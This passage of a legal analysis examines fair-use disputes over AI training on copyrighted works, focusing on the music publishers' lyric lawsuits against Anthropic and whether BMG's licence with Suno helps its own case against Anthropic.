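Chhabria called Alsup's analogy "inapt" because teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought Alsup had focused on how transformative the training was and brushed aside the most important factor, market harm.

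Chhabria is right about the scale. A school might produce one or two novelists in a generation, and they take years to write a book. The analogy to schoolchildren also leaves out the copying. A developer copies the books it uses for training, which a child doesn't do when reading a library book. A school that photocopied whole novels for its pupils would need a licence or a defence.

But Alsup's argument doesn't depend only on the number of competing works. If one original verse about heartbreak is lawful competition, it isn't obvious why a million of them should count as harm. Both judges had to follow *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which Accolade had copied Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair even though Accolade's new games competed with Sega's, and that Sega couldn't use copyright to keep competitors out.

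The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in 2015, when it ruled for Google in a case over its book search. It gave the example of a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a search result, and so doesn't buy the biography it came from. The author loses a sale, but the court said copyright doesn't protect against this kind of loss, because nobody owns a historical fact. By the same logic, a songwriter can't use copyright to stop others from writing about heartbreak.

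Chhabria answers that no earlier use of copyrighted work had nearly as much capacity to flood a market as AI training does. A court can ignore competition from a handful of new video games without weakening anyone's incentive to create, but perhaps not competition from an unlimited supply of novels. The statute gives him some support. It requires judges to consider the effect of "the use", which here is the training, and it doesn't limit the relevant effects to those caused by infringing output.

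The two judges disagree about which losses count. Alsup would count lost sales only when the competing work takes protected expression from the original, while Chhabria would count them whenever the unlicensed copying made the competition possible. Alsup's view fits the older cases better, but Chhabria's better explains why Congress told courts to consider a work's value as well as its market. The Ninth Circuit hasn't chosen between these views in either case, so Judge Lee has two conflicting opinions from her own district and doesn't have to follow either.

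### The Copyright Office's answer

The previous month, on 9 May 2025, the US Copyright Office had released the third part of its study of copyright and AI, which deals with training. It concluded that some training uses may be fair and others may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports. Like Chhabria, it accepted the market dilution argument, but it disagreed with both Californian judges on licence fees.

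The Office said the fourth factor disfavours unlicensed training where licensing markets exist or are likely to develop. If owners and developers can't make licensing work in some part of an industry, there is no functioning market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. The Office found that voluntary licensing was growing quickly but unevenly, and it advised the government to let the market develop before intervening.

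This approach is close to *Texaco*, the photocopying case, in which the court counted lost licence fees because the company had an easy way to pay them. Evidence of licensing therefore matters a great deal. A music publisher could point to a dozen deals, and a developer could answer that none of them was for training a text model on lyrics. Neither side would need this evidence under Alsup's approach.

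The Office answers the circularity problem by distinguishing real licensing markets from theoretical ones. If companies regularly buy a licence, the owner isn't inventing the fee for the lawsuit. This resolves the earlier example, in which the publisher could charge the critic as much as it liked, but not the case of companies that pay because they fear losing in court, since their payments are real too.

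The Copyright Office's report does not bind courts. The Office advises Congress, and judges interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, though they can adopt the report's reasoning if they find it persuasive. The Office released the report as a "pre-publication version" and said a final one would follow. The day after the release, the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged her removal in court. None of this makes the legal analysis wrong, but a defendant can reasonably describe the report as a draft by an adviser.

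### How far do the rulings conflict?

The AI decisions on lost licence fees are consistent with each other and follow the same pattern as the older ones about quilts, posters and choirs. The courts in *Ross* saw little or no new purpose in the copying, and counted the licensing market even though Thomson Reuters had sold nothing in it. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* saw a strongly transformative use, and disregarded the licensing market even though AI companies were already spending money in it.

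The Copyright Office's approach fits that pattern less well, because it would let licensing count against a developer even when the training is transformative. On 29 October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, urged another court to do the same in a brief filed in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. The Alliance argues that training isn't transformative, that "robust" markets for training licences exist, and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't help OpenAI. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing those cases, must follow Second Circuit precedent, including *Texaco* and *Bill Graham*.

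If Judge Lee considers the training transformative, as both of her colleagues did, *Tresóna* will count against BMG's argument about lost licence fees. BMG could argue market dilution instead, but it would need evidence about the market for lyrics, and a licence for a music generator provides little.

| Ruling or report | Was the training transformative? | Did lost licence fees count? | Did dilution count? | Status |
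|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | No | Yes, a potential market was enough | Not at issue | Upheld on appeal |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Minimally, at best | Yes, the market was developing | Not at issue | Binding within the Third Circuit |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Yes | No | It could, but the authors lacked evidence | Covers only thirteen authors |
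| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Depends on the use | Yes, where licensing is available or likely | Yes | Pre-publication advice, not binding |

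## How do music publishers and Anthropic argue over licensing in court?

The publishers in Concord I argue that Anthropic should have paid to train Claude on their lyrics, as other AI companies have paid to train on their songs. Anthropic answers that training is transformative, so the publishers have no right to a fee even if other companies pay one. Judge Lee heard both arguments in October 2026, and no fair-use ruling had been reported by early December.

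Her ruling will matter to BMG because both cases are against Anthropic and mostly about lyrics, and BMG cites Concord I in a footnote to its complaint. The Concord publishers have also had much longer to gather evidence. Since suing in October 2023, they have obtained Anthropic's internal records, taken testimony from Dario Amodei and hired experts, while BMG is still arguing about which of its claims can go ahead.

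The ruling won't automatically decide BMG's case, though. If the publishers lose, BMG can say it wasn't a party and offer its own evidence, but it will have to persuade the same judge to reach a different result. If Anthropic loses, BMG can ask Judge Lee to stop Anthropic from arguing the same point again. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) but left the decision to trial judges. Anthropic could object that BMG's songs and licences are different.

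### Why did Judge Lee refuse an injunction?

The publishers first sued in Nashville, and the case moved to California in June 2024. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Anthropic until the case was over. In January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its lyric filters, a promise that addressed Claude's outputs but not its training. Anthropic argued that keeping current and future lyrics out of its training data would be complicated because they appear all over the internet, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

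Judge Lee refused the injunction in March 2025. The publishers had to show they would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and she found that damages would be enough, Music Business Worldwide reported. She also considered the proposed order too broad, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She said the publishers were in effect asking her to define a licensing market for AI training while fair use was still unsettled.

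An unpaid fee is a poor basis for an injunction. Publishers who complain that Anthropic didn't pay imply that they would have accepted money, which a court can order a defendant to pay at the end of a case.

Judge Lee's remark about the licensing market is harder for the publishers to answer. They had few music deals to show her in March 2025, because Universal didn't license Udio and Klay until that autumn. They can now point to an existing market, but that doesn't answer her point that the fair use question comes first, because it determines whether anyone has to buy a licence. She didn't decide in March 2025 whether training was fair use.

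### Lyric sites and the royalty pool

On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked for summary judgment on the main issues. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they seek a ruling that Anthropic copied the lyrics of 499 songs, in training Claude and in its outputs, and that none of this copying was fair use. They say the case isn't "a referendum on AI technology" and that they have licensed songs to many AI companies. In their view, Anthropic can buy a licence too, or stop training on lyrics.

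The publishers claim that Anthropic has harmed three markets, starting with the market for displaying lyrics. LyricFind and Musixmatch pay the publishers for lyrics and supply them to Google, Lyrics.com and others. Genius, Spotify and Apple Music also have licences. People use these services to look up a song's words, find a translation, or identify a song from a half-remembered line. The publishers say Claude has answered all these kinds of request with their lyrics, and that in their own investigation it reproduced the lyrics of all 499 songs exactly or almost exactly.

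That is strong evidence of what the Claude models tested could do, but weaker evidence that lyric sites lost visitors, because an investigator who asks Claude for a lyric as a test wasn't going to visit Genius instead. The publishers therefore rely on a rule that lets courts consider what would happen if everybody behaved as the defendant did. If every chatbot recited lyrics on request, lyric sites would plausibly lose visitors and pay publishers less.

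The publishers' second complaint is that new lyrics written by Claude dilute the market. They give the example of an advertiser who asks Claude for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. They also describe how streaming services such as Spotify pay for music, by dividing a pool of money according to each song's share of all streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million and one publisher's songs account for 1 million of 100 million streams. The publisher gets $10,000. If AI-generated songs add 10 million streams and the pool stays the same size, the publisher gets about $9,090, even though people listened to its songs just as often.

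The arithmetic is sound, but it isn't clear how much of the loss Claude causes. Claude writes lyrics, which somebody has to turn into a recording and upload before they can earn a share of the pool. The publishers would have to separate Claude's contribution from the contribution of music generators, and then show that Claude's lyrics would have been less competitive if Anthropic hadn't trained it on theirs. They cite interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude, in which creative workers worried about "streaming platform saturation". The interviews show that musicians fear dilution and that Anthropic knew it, but not that dilution has happened.

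### Do the Udio and Klay licences help?

The publishers' third argument is that Anthropic is undermining the market for training licences. They give it about one page near the end of a 35-page brief. They may have played it down because the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both refused to count lost training fees, whereas Judge Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, had encouraged future plaintiffs to argue dilution.

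Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers. They also say they have licensed songs for training to several companies, including Udio and Klay, and are exploring more deals. They cite *VHT*, in which the Ninth Circuit accepted a handful of licences as evidence of a real market.

The publishers call the market "already thriving and well established" and, in the next paragraph, accuse Anthropic of destroying it "as it is still developing". A market could be doing well now and still be vulnerable. But music companies signed most of their AI deals after Anthropic had been training without licences for years, so Anthropic evidently didn't stop the market from growing. The publishers could reply that there would have been more deals, at higher prices, if developers had known they had to pay. That is plausible, since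 few companies want to pay for something a rival takes for free. The argument would be much stronger if a developer testified that it had turned down a licence for this reason.

The publishers gain little here from asking what would happen if every developer did what Anthropic did. Income from training licences would disappear, but someone would still have to show that the publishers were entitled to it. In addition, Udio and Klay make music products, so their licences don't show what the developer of a general-purpose model would pay for lyrics alone.

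In the *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026), which lists many of these deals, music trade groups argue that a market for training licences already exists and that this removes the danger of circular reasoning. But the fact that some companies pay for licences doesn't prove that the law requires them, just as charging walkers a toll doesn't prove that a path is private.

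Book, news and scientific publishers joined the Authors Guild in filing a second brief on the same side. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) describes the market for licensing AI data as robust. The groups say unlicensed training interferes with the agreements that copyright owners are signing with technology companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). News publishers' deals with OpenAI and Amazon involve buyers more like Anthropic, but those deals don't cover lyrics.

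### Anthropic's case for training without a licence

Anthropic filed its reply and its own request for summary judgment on 20 April. Anthropic compares training to the way a person reads and rereads books, poems and lyrics and absorbs their themes and style. It says that training gives Claude abilities far beyond the texts, including the ability to "reason, explain, code and create", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). It also argues that copyright exists to serve the public, and that letting owners veto a technology like this would defeat that purpose.

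The comparison with a reader has the same weakness as Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because people don't copy a book to read it. Anthropic has a better argument in the range of things Claude can do. It says it used lyrics to "help Claude understand human language", according to PYMNTS, a business-news site.

The publishers had anticipated this in March. They argue that the judge should consider what Anthropic did with their lyrics, not what it did with billions of other texts. They say there is no evidence that training on lyrics helped Claude write code or interpret X-rays, and that Anthropic trained on them so that Claude would supply existing lyrics and write new ones. They criticise the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* for considering training on text in general without asking what each author's work contributed.

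How the court resolves this disagreement will largely determine whether the licences matter. If the use is teaching language to a computer from a huge collection of text, it has little in common with what a songwriter does, and *Tresóna* weighs against any claim to a lost fee. If the use is teaching a computer to supply lyrics, it is close to the publishers' own business. *Warhol* gives the publishers some support, because the Supreme Court examined one specific use of a photograph. But the publishers' approach is hard to apply to training. A developer can rarely trace an ability to one text, so almost any copyright owner could say that its work contributed nothing to Claude's ability to write code, even if the collection as a whole was essential.

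According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues that the publishers can't claim a market for training licences. It made a similar argument in *Bartz*, where Anthropic (2025) contended that a transformative use causes no market harm the law recognises. It also argued that no workable market existed for licensing the authors' books to train language models, and that Claude's benefits to the public outweighed any effect on the market.

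The first of those arguments is the safest for Anthropic in Concord I, because it would succeed however many licences the publishers had sold. The claim that no workable market exists is riskier now, because the publishers can point to Klay. Anthropic could still say that a company can negotiate with a few music publishers but not with everyone who has written something on the web. That fairly describes the problem for a general-purpose model, but it is less persuasive for lyrics, because the publishers in this case control the rights to millions of songs and have already shown that they will license them.

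### Is competition the same as substitution?

Anthropic answers the dilution argument by saying that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition", as quoted by Complete Music Update. A new lyric by Claude may compete with songs in general, but Anthropic says it doesn't replace any particular song. The publishers think the advertiser's jingle is a substitute because it does the same job as the lyric the advertiser would otherwise have bought. Their argument is most convincing for anonymous, functional writing, whereas the 499 songs in the case include work by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys.

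Anthropic also quoted Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The publishers filed their motion the same month. The remark is damaging because listed companies are supposed to tell investors about serious threats to their income, and Universal was telling a judge that AI-written lyrics caused it serious harm.

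But the two statements don't flatly contradict each other. Universal is so large that it could lose millions of dollars without the loss mattering to its investors. Its remark was also about current royalties, not visits to lyric sites or fees for training licences, whereas the fourth fair use factor includes harm to a potential market. The remark mainly weakens any claim that AI songs had already taken a significant part of Universal's income by early 2026.

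Several groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In CCIA (2026), trade associations argue that training is transformative, that copyright should promote progress rather than "protectionism", and that the dilution theory is a misreading of fair use. Chamber of Progress and Engine, two technology advocacy groups, say the publishers want to turn copyright into "an anti-competition law", according to Constantine Cannon, a law firm that filed their brief. Technology companies benefit if they don't have to pay for training data, and the groups supporting the publishers benefit if they do.

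Some of Anthropic's other supporters don't sell AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long campaigned for broad fair-use rights, filed a brief asking Judge Lee to grant Anthropic's motion (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). A group of copyright law professors also asked her to grant it. The lawyer who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World discloses on its page *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* that he joined a professors' brief. The page lists two briefs supporting the publishers and four supporting Anthropic. The numbers don't matter much, since a judge may ignore such briefs and they can't supply missing evidence about the market for lyrics.

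### Who is responsible when Claude recites a lyric?

Anthropic argues that the user who asks Claude for a lyric is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples in the case. It doesn't argue that people should be free to get lyrics from Claude, and the publishers quote Amodei's testimony that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". Anthropic also says it has long had filters against reproducing lyrics and has since strengthened them, according to PayAuthors.

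The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training data and built the system, and that some users received lyrics they hadn't asked for. They also cite decisions in which courts treated copies supplied to a copyright owner's investigator as infringing. Those decisions may resolve the objection about the publishers' agents on the question of infringement, but the investigators' requests still don't count as lost visits to lyric sites.

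The issue became more important on 20 April, when Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) permanently ended the publishers' claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. If Judge Lee decides that only users directly infringe when Claude recites a lyric, the publishers will have no copyright claim left against Anthropic over those outputs. They could still use the outputs as evidence of why Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics.

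### If Claude didn't need lyrics, why copy them?

According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argued on 17 August that Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics defeats its fair-use defence. They also argued that Claude's lyric outputs show Anthropic's real reason for copying the lyrics.

This puts Anthropic in an awkward position. The publishers can argue that it should pay for lyrics if it says they are important to Claude, or ask what justified copying them if it says they are unimportant. The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*, six weeks later, gives the publishers some support, because the judges wouldn't excuse copying that merely made a developer's job easier.

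According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic replied on 8 September that it needed essentially all publicly available web text to build a general-purpose model, and that it collected lyrics only as a by-product. These claims are consistent, since a dictionary compiler may need millions of sentences without needing any particular one. It would be odd to call the whole project unjustified because each sentence was dispensable.

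But lyrics are easier to separate from the rest of the web than a random sentence is, because they are recognisable and many of them sit on sites that display little else. Anthropic also has some ability to recognise lyrics, since it has filters meant to stop Claude from reciting them. It could at least have left out the main lyric sites, though searching all of its training data would be far harder, because people quote songs in reviews, forum posts and novels.

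The publishers' argument that Anthropic did not need lyrics also affects what a licence would be worth. Suppose Claude would be just as good without any lyrics, and removing them would cost Anthropic $200,000. Anthropic would then have no reason to pay more than $200,000 for permission to keep them, or 20 cents a song for a million songs. Winning this argument may therefore reduce the fee the publishers say they lost. Their other argument, that Anthropic wanted Claude to supply lyrics to users, avoids this problem because, if true, it makes lyrics more valuable to Anthropic and training less transformative.

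### What did the judge want to know?

Judge Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens demand for their songs, according to EconoTimes. Their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months and argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market.

That is about 650 requests a day. The figure shows that people use Claude to write lyrics, but it doesn't answer the judge's question. It doesn't separate users who might otherwise have hired a songwriter, such as an advertising agency, from those who never would have, such as someone who wants a silly verse for a colleague's leaving party. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the publishers hadn't identified any specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

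Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Judge Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence that day, suggesting that even "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. This was a bad sign for the publishers' claim to lost remix fees, because they had compared Claude's mash-ups to commercial remixes, which normally need a licence.

At a second hearing, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test an argument they go on to accept, so neither hearing is a reliable guide to the result.

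The categories matter because they affect different markets. When Claude recites a lyric, it may take a visitor from a licensed lyric site. A mash-up may compete with licensed remixes, and a new lyric with commissioned songwriting. A computer program competes with none of these. Anthropic benefits if the judge assesses the purpose of training mainly by looking at programs and business documents, and attributes recited lyrics to users, while the publishers benefit if she considers training and lyric outputs together.

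Judge Lee asked at the first hearing how to "slice and dice" the case. If she rules on training separately, the publishers must rely on the training licences and dilution, where the law or the evidence is uncertain. If she treats training and recitation as parts of one use, they can rely on the fees that lyric sites have paid for years. The lyric sites' licences have nothing to do with AI, but they may be the publishers' best evidence of a market, because nobody doubts that displaying a whole lyric publicly normally requires payment.

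She could also refuse both sides' requests and send the case to trial. To win summary judgment, a party has to show that no important fact is in dispute. Anthropic says the publishers haven't shown undisputed market harm, but Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use. Unclear evidence about demand for lyrics could therefore prevent either side from winning now. At trial, a jury could settle disputed facts, such as whether Claude took business from lyric sites, and the judge would then decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

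### The second Concord case

A ruling in Concord I won't resolve the publishers' piracy claims. They couldn't add those claims to the first case, so on 28 January 2026 they filed Concord II, which accuses Anthropic of using BitTorrent to obtain sheet music and songbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). In March Anthropic asked the court to pause the second case until it had decided key issues in Concord I, because much of the new case repeated the same infringement theories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic later sought a partial dismissal, which the publishers opposed as a set of "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. The 4 November dismissal with permission to amend, which Law360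 reported, was in Concord II, not Concord I. BMG's suit covers both training and torrenting, so a decision for Anthropic in Concord I would threaten only part of it.

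## Does BMG's deal with Suno help or hurt its case against Anthropic?

BMG can now tell Judge Lee that an AI company pays to use its songs, including their words. That helps BMG a little on fair use, but the deal is weak evidence of what a chatbot developer would pay for lyrics alone. The deal also makes an injunction harder to get. Neither BMG nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly how the deal affects the lawsuit, so this section infers their likely arguments from other cases and the facts of the two disputes.

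### Can BMG license one AI company and sue another?

BMG can license Suno and sue Anthropic without being legally inconsistent. The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to copy a work and to authorise others to copy it, so they can choose whom to authorise, for what purpose and at what price. BMG lets LyricFind display its lyrics, but this doesn't entitle an unlicensed site to display them, and Suno's licence likewise gives Anthropic no rights.

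BMG could lose its claim if it had deliberately given up the right to object (waiver) or led Anthropic to believe it wouldn't sue. It did neither. It sent a cease-and-desist letter, sued, and signed with Suno while the suit was pending. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the file-sharing service Napster argued that record companies had waived their rights by helping to popularise music downloads. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the companies had only sought partners for their own download businesses. The Supreme Court said in *Petrella v. MGM* (2014) that owners don't have to challenge every infringement.

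Music companies often change their minds about AI companies. In April 2026, the French company Believe blocked the distribution of music made with Suno, Axios reported. It licensed Suno that September. Like BMG, Warner is suing Anthropic while licensing Suno.

BMG's statements about the deal could hurt its case more than the deal itself. Complete Music Update reported that Anthropic has already used Universal's remarks to investors against Universal. When BMG announced the Suno agreement, Celine Joshua praised its "new creative possibilities for artists and their fans", according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic could quote that if BMG argues that generative AI threatens songwriting. BMG could reasonably answer that Joshua was praising a service that pays artists and lets them choose whether to take part.

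### How close is Suno's use to Anthropic's?

The two uses overlap in the rights involved and differ in almost everything else.

| | Suno's licensed use | Anthropic's disputed use |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Recordings and compositions | Compositions only, mostly lyrics |
| Model | Music generator | General-purpose language model |
| What users get | Songs and remixes | Answers, computer code, documents and sometimes lyrics |
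| Can the developer do without BMG's songs? | Suno apparently launched v6 before adding them | Anthropic says similar works are interchangeable |
| Consent | Artists and songwriters choose whether to take part | BMG says it gave none |
| Past use | Settled | In dispute |

The fourth row greatly affects what a licence is worth. In Concord I, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, declared under oath that the company had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically. He added that similar works "are considered fungible" (interchangeable) "for purposes of the model", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*.

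Suppose three publishers each control a million lyrics and a developer needs only a million. Each publisher will undercut the others to make the sale, and the price could fall to almost nothing. But if the developer needs all three million, no publisher has to undercut the others. Anthropic has said that it needed essentially all the text on the public web. BMG can use that statement to argue that Anthropic would have had to buy BMG's lyrics as well as everyone else's.

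Even then, BMG would be selling a small part of what Anthropic needed. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic says it gathered hundreds of billions of words. If the total was 500 billion, and each of BMG's four million compositions has 300 words of lyrics, BMG's whole catalogue would make up about a quarter of one per cent of the text. At the same length per song, the 493 songs in the lawsuit would total about 150,000 words.

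Suno could evidently train a model without BMG's catalogue too, but its remix tools need particular artists to cooperate, and Anthropic doesn't.

The opt-in creates a different problem for BMG. If songwriters must agree before an AI company can train on their work, then even if Anthropic had answered the letter, BMG would have had to ask thousands of writers and could have licensed only the songs they approved. Anthropic could argue that this shows there is no workable market in complete training sets. BMG could reply that Anthropic should have licensed the available songs and left out the rest. The argument depends on what the opt-in covers, which the companies haven't explained.

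### Did BMG sell the right that Anthropic took?

BMG can argue that it has sold Suno the same right that it accuses Anthropic of taking. The agreement covers compositions, and a developer that trains a model on a sung recording copies the words along with the tune. Suno's product also includes lyrics, and Axios reports that v6 users can change a single lyric by typing an instruction. BMG could add that in *VHT* the Ninth Circuit accepted a handful of licences as evidence of a market, and that Thomson Reuters won *Ross* without having sold any.

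This argument works if Judge Lee defines the market broadly, as licences to train generative AI on songs. Anthropic would define it as licences to use lyrics as a small part of the training text for a general-purpose model, and no sale of such a licence is publicly known. The fair-use statute doesn't say how broadly to define a market.

In *McGucken*, a case about photographs of a lake in Death Valley, the Ninth Circuit said that an infringing use would destroy a market for derivative works if the infringing work is "of the same type as existing works by licensed users". The Concord I publishers quote this passage in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). A lyric that Claude writes is fairly close to what Suno's users make, but a spreadsheet formula is not. BMG therefore benefits if the judge considers training together with the lyrics Claude produces. According to PayAuthors,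 Anthropic argues that *Warhol* requires her to consider them separately.

For training alone, the narrow definition probably fits the cases better. Making songs and remixes with the artists' help seems "markedly different" (*Bill Graham*) from teaching a computer to use language.

The contract's terms could change this assessment. The law firm MBHB says in *Harmonizing AI and Copyright* that recent decisions require "clear, concrete evidence" that a licensing market existed. The announcement is not very concrete, since it gives no prices and doesn't mention training. BMG would have a much better argument if the contract lets Suno train on compositions and sets a separate fee for it. If the contract mainly covers products built around participating artists, it would support Anthropic's view that Suno was buying a partnership.

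### Why might Suno pay when Anthropic wouldn't?

Suno's songs can compete directly with BMG's, but most of what Claude writes can't, so Suno probably has the weaker fair-use defence. Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* notes that two Californian rulings favoured the developers of language models on the first fair-use factor, but says the results could differ for Suno and Udio.

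A company with a weak defence should be willing to pay more. Suppose Suno and Anthropic copied the same songs, and each would owe BMG $10 million if it lost in court. If Suno thinks it has a 60% chance of losing, it should pay up to $6 million to avoid the risk. If Anthropic thinks its chance is 20%, it should pay no more than $2 million. The most Suno should pay for the same songs is therefore three times the most Anthropic should pay.

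Suno was also sued in Germany by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court found that Suno wasn't entitled to use the music GEMA represents, and ordered it to disclose its revenue and pay damages, Music Business Worldwide reports. Suno said it might appeal.

BMG and Suno announced their agreement 12 days after the ruling. They had presumably been negotiating before then, but Suno must have known it might lose. German law has specific copyright exceptions but no general fair-use defence. Because the agreement is global, Suno was partly paying for permission in countries where American fair use doesn't protect it. Anthropic could argue that the fee doesn't show what permission is worth in the United States, the only country whose law applies in BMG's suit. Neither company has said how the payment is divided between countries.

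### Does it matter that the deal came after the lawsuit?

Anthropic began training its models as early as February 2021, according to BMG's complaint. BMG signed with Suno five and a half years later, almost five months after it sued Anthropic. Anthropic can argue that it couldn't have harmed a market that didn't exist in 2021, and that a copyright owner shouldn't be able to create evidence during a lawsuit.

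The first objection is hard to reconcile with the statute, which refers to a "potential market". *Napster* also helps BMG. Record companies were only starting to sell downloads when Napster's users began swapping songs, but the Ninth Circuit held that owners keep the right to develop new markets even if the copying hasn't harmed an established one. Judge Lee has to follow that decision, but she could distinguish it because Napster's users wanted to listen to the songs, which the court didn't consider transformative. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit went further and counted a market that was still developing years after the copying.

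But counting every later deal would be unfair to people who copy before anyone is selling licences, because they couldn't know at the time whether their copying was fair use. A developer might copy a lyric lawfully in 2021 and find in 2026 that the same act was unlawful, only because other companies had started to buy licences.

Judge Lee could avoid this by considering each round of copying separately. BMG alleges that Anthropic trains each model on a newly copied collection of text. There was no established market in music training licences for Anthropic to join in 2021, but a developer preparing a model in late 2026 would know of a dozen music deals. It would probably be fairest to give the Suno agreement real weight for copying after 12 August 2026 and very little for copying years earlier. BMG would then need evidence that Anthropic was still copying its lyrics after that date. Under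 Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 15(d), the judge could let BMG add later events to its complaint.

Another music publisher, Round Hill, has already taken this approach. It sued both Suno and Anthropic in August 2026. In the Anthropic suit, it treats each model release as a new act of copying and names four models from that June and July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. If a judge accepts this argument, deals from 2025 would predate some of the copying, and the timing objection would be much weaker.

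Round Hill's evidence also shows why judges might distrust recent deals. Round Hill cites PLAI as an example of a working market, but GEMA launched that licensing service less than a month before Round Hill sued. GEMA says PLAI is for tools that help people create music, and it treats generative AI licences separately.

BMG's deal with Suno is better evidence of a licensing market than the launch of a service, because it involves a real buyer with its own interests. Suno is unlikely to have signed as a favour to BMG, since it was still defending lawsuits by Universal and Sony over its earlier training, and every licence it signs makes it harder for Suno to deny that a market exists. However, the agreement also settled Suno's past use, so the usual doubts about settlement licences still apply.

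### Would BMG still get an injunction?

BMG wants a permanent injunction to stop Anthropic from infringing its songs. Winning the case wouldn't guarantee one. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wins at trial must still show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies can't adequately compensate for that injury.
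3. An injunction is justified after comparing the hardship it would cause the defendant with the hardship the owner would suffer without one.
4. An injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit applies the same test in copyright cases. BMG's licensing matters mainly to the first two requirements, because a company that sells licenses will struggle to argue that money can't compensate it for unlicensed use.

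MercExchange had the same problem. It owned a patent on a method of selling goods online and had tried to license it to eBay. The trial judge refused an injunction partly because MercExchange was willing to sell licences. The Supreme Court said he was wrong if he meant that a patent owner willing to license could never get an injunction, since university researchers, for example, may reasonably prefer licensing an invention to manufacturing it. It sent the case back, and in 2007 the judge considered all four requirements for an injunction and refused again.

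BMG says Anthropic deprived it of licence fees, but also says BMG has "no adequate remedy at law", meaning that money wouldn't be enough. Anthropic could already have pointed to BMG's licences with lyric sites to argue that money would be enough. It can now point to a licence with an AI company, which is a much closer comparison.

Judge Lee's refusal of a preliminary injunction in Concord I suggests how she might view the Suno deal. The publishers had argued that Anthropic's copying weakened their position in future negotiations with AI developers and damaged their relationships with songwriters. She found that they had no evidence that the copying reduced their licence fees, according to Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*. BMG would find it even harder to prove harm to its negotiating position, because it reached a deal with Suno while, as BMG alleges,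 Anthropic was still using its lyrics without paying. BMG could argue that Suno would otherwise have paid more, but it would need testimony or documents from the negotiations to show this.

BMG has a better argument about control. Besides money, its deal with Suno gave artists and songwriters a choice about taking part and included safeguards against mass copying. If a court only orders Anthropic to pay, a songwriter who objects to AI training still can't refuse. *Napster* gives this argument some support. The Ninth Circuit declined to make the record companies accept royalties instead of an injunction, because that would have taken away their power to say no. But *Napster* came five years before *eBay*, which made injunctions harder to get.

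Past licences don't always prevent an injunction under the newer test. In *Acumed v. Stryker* (2008), the Federal Circuit upheld an injunction for the owner of a patent on a surgical nail, even though the owner had licensed two other companies. The court said a judge may consider who the earlier licensees were and how the new infringer differs from them. BMG could argue that it accepts Suno because Suno agreed to its conditions, and that Anthropic has agreed to none. Statements from songwriters who turned down the Suno offer would help by showing that payment alone wouldn't satisfy at least some of them.

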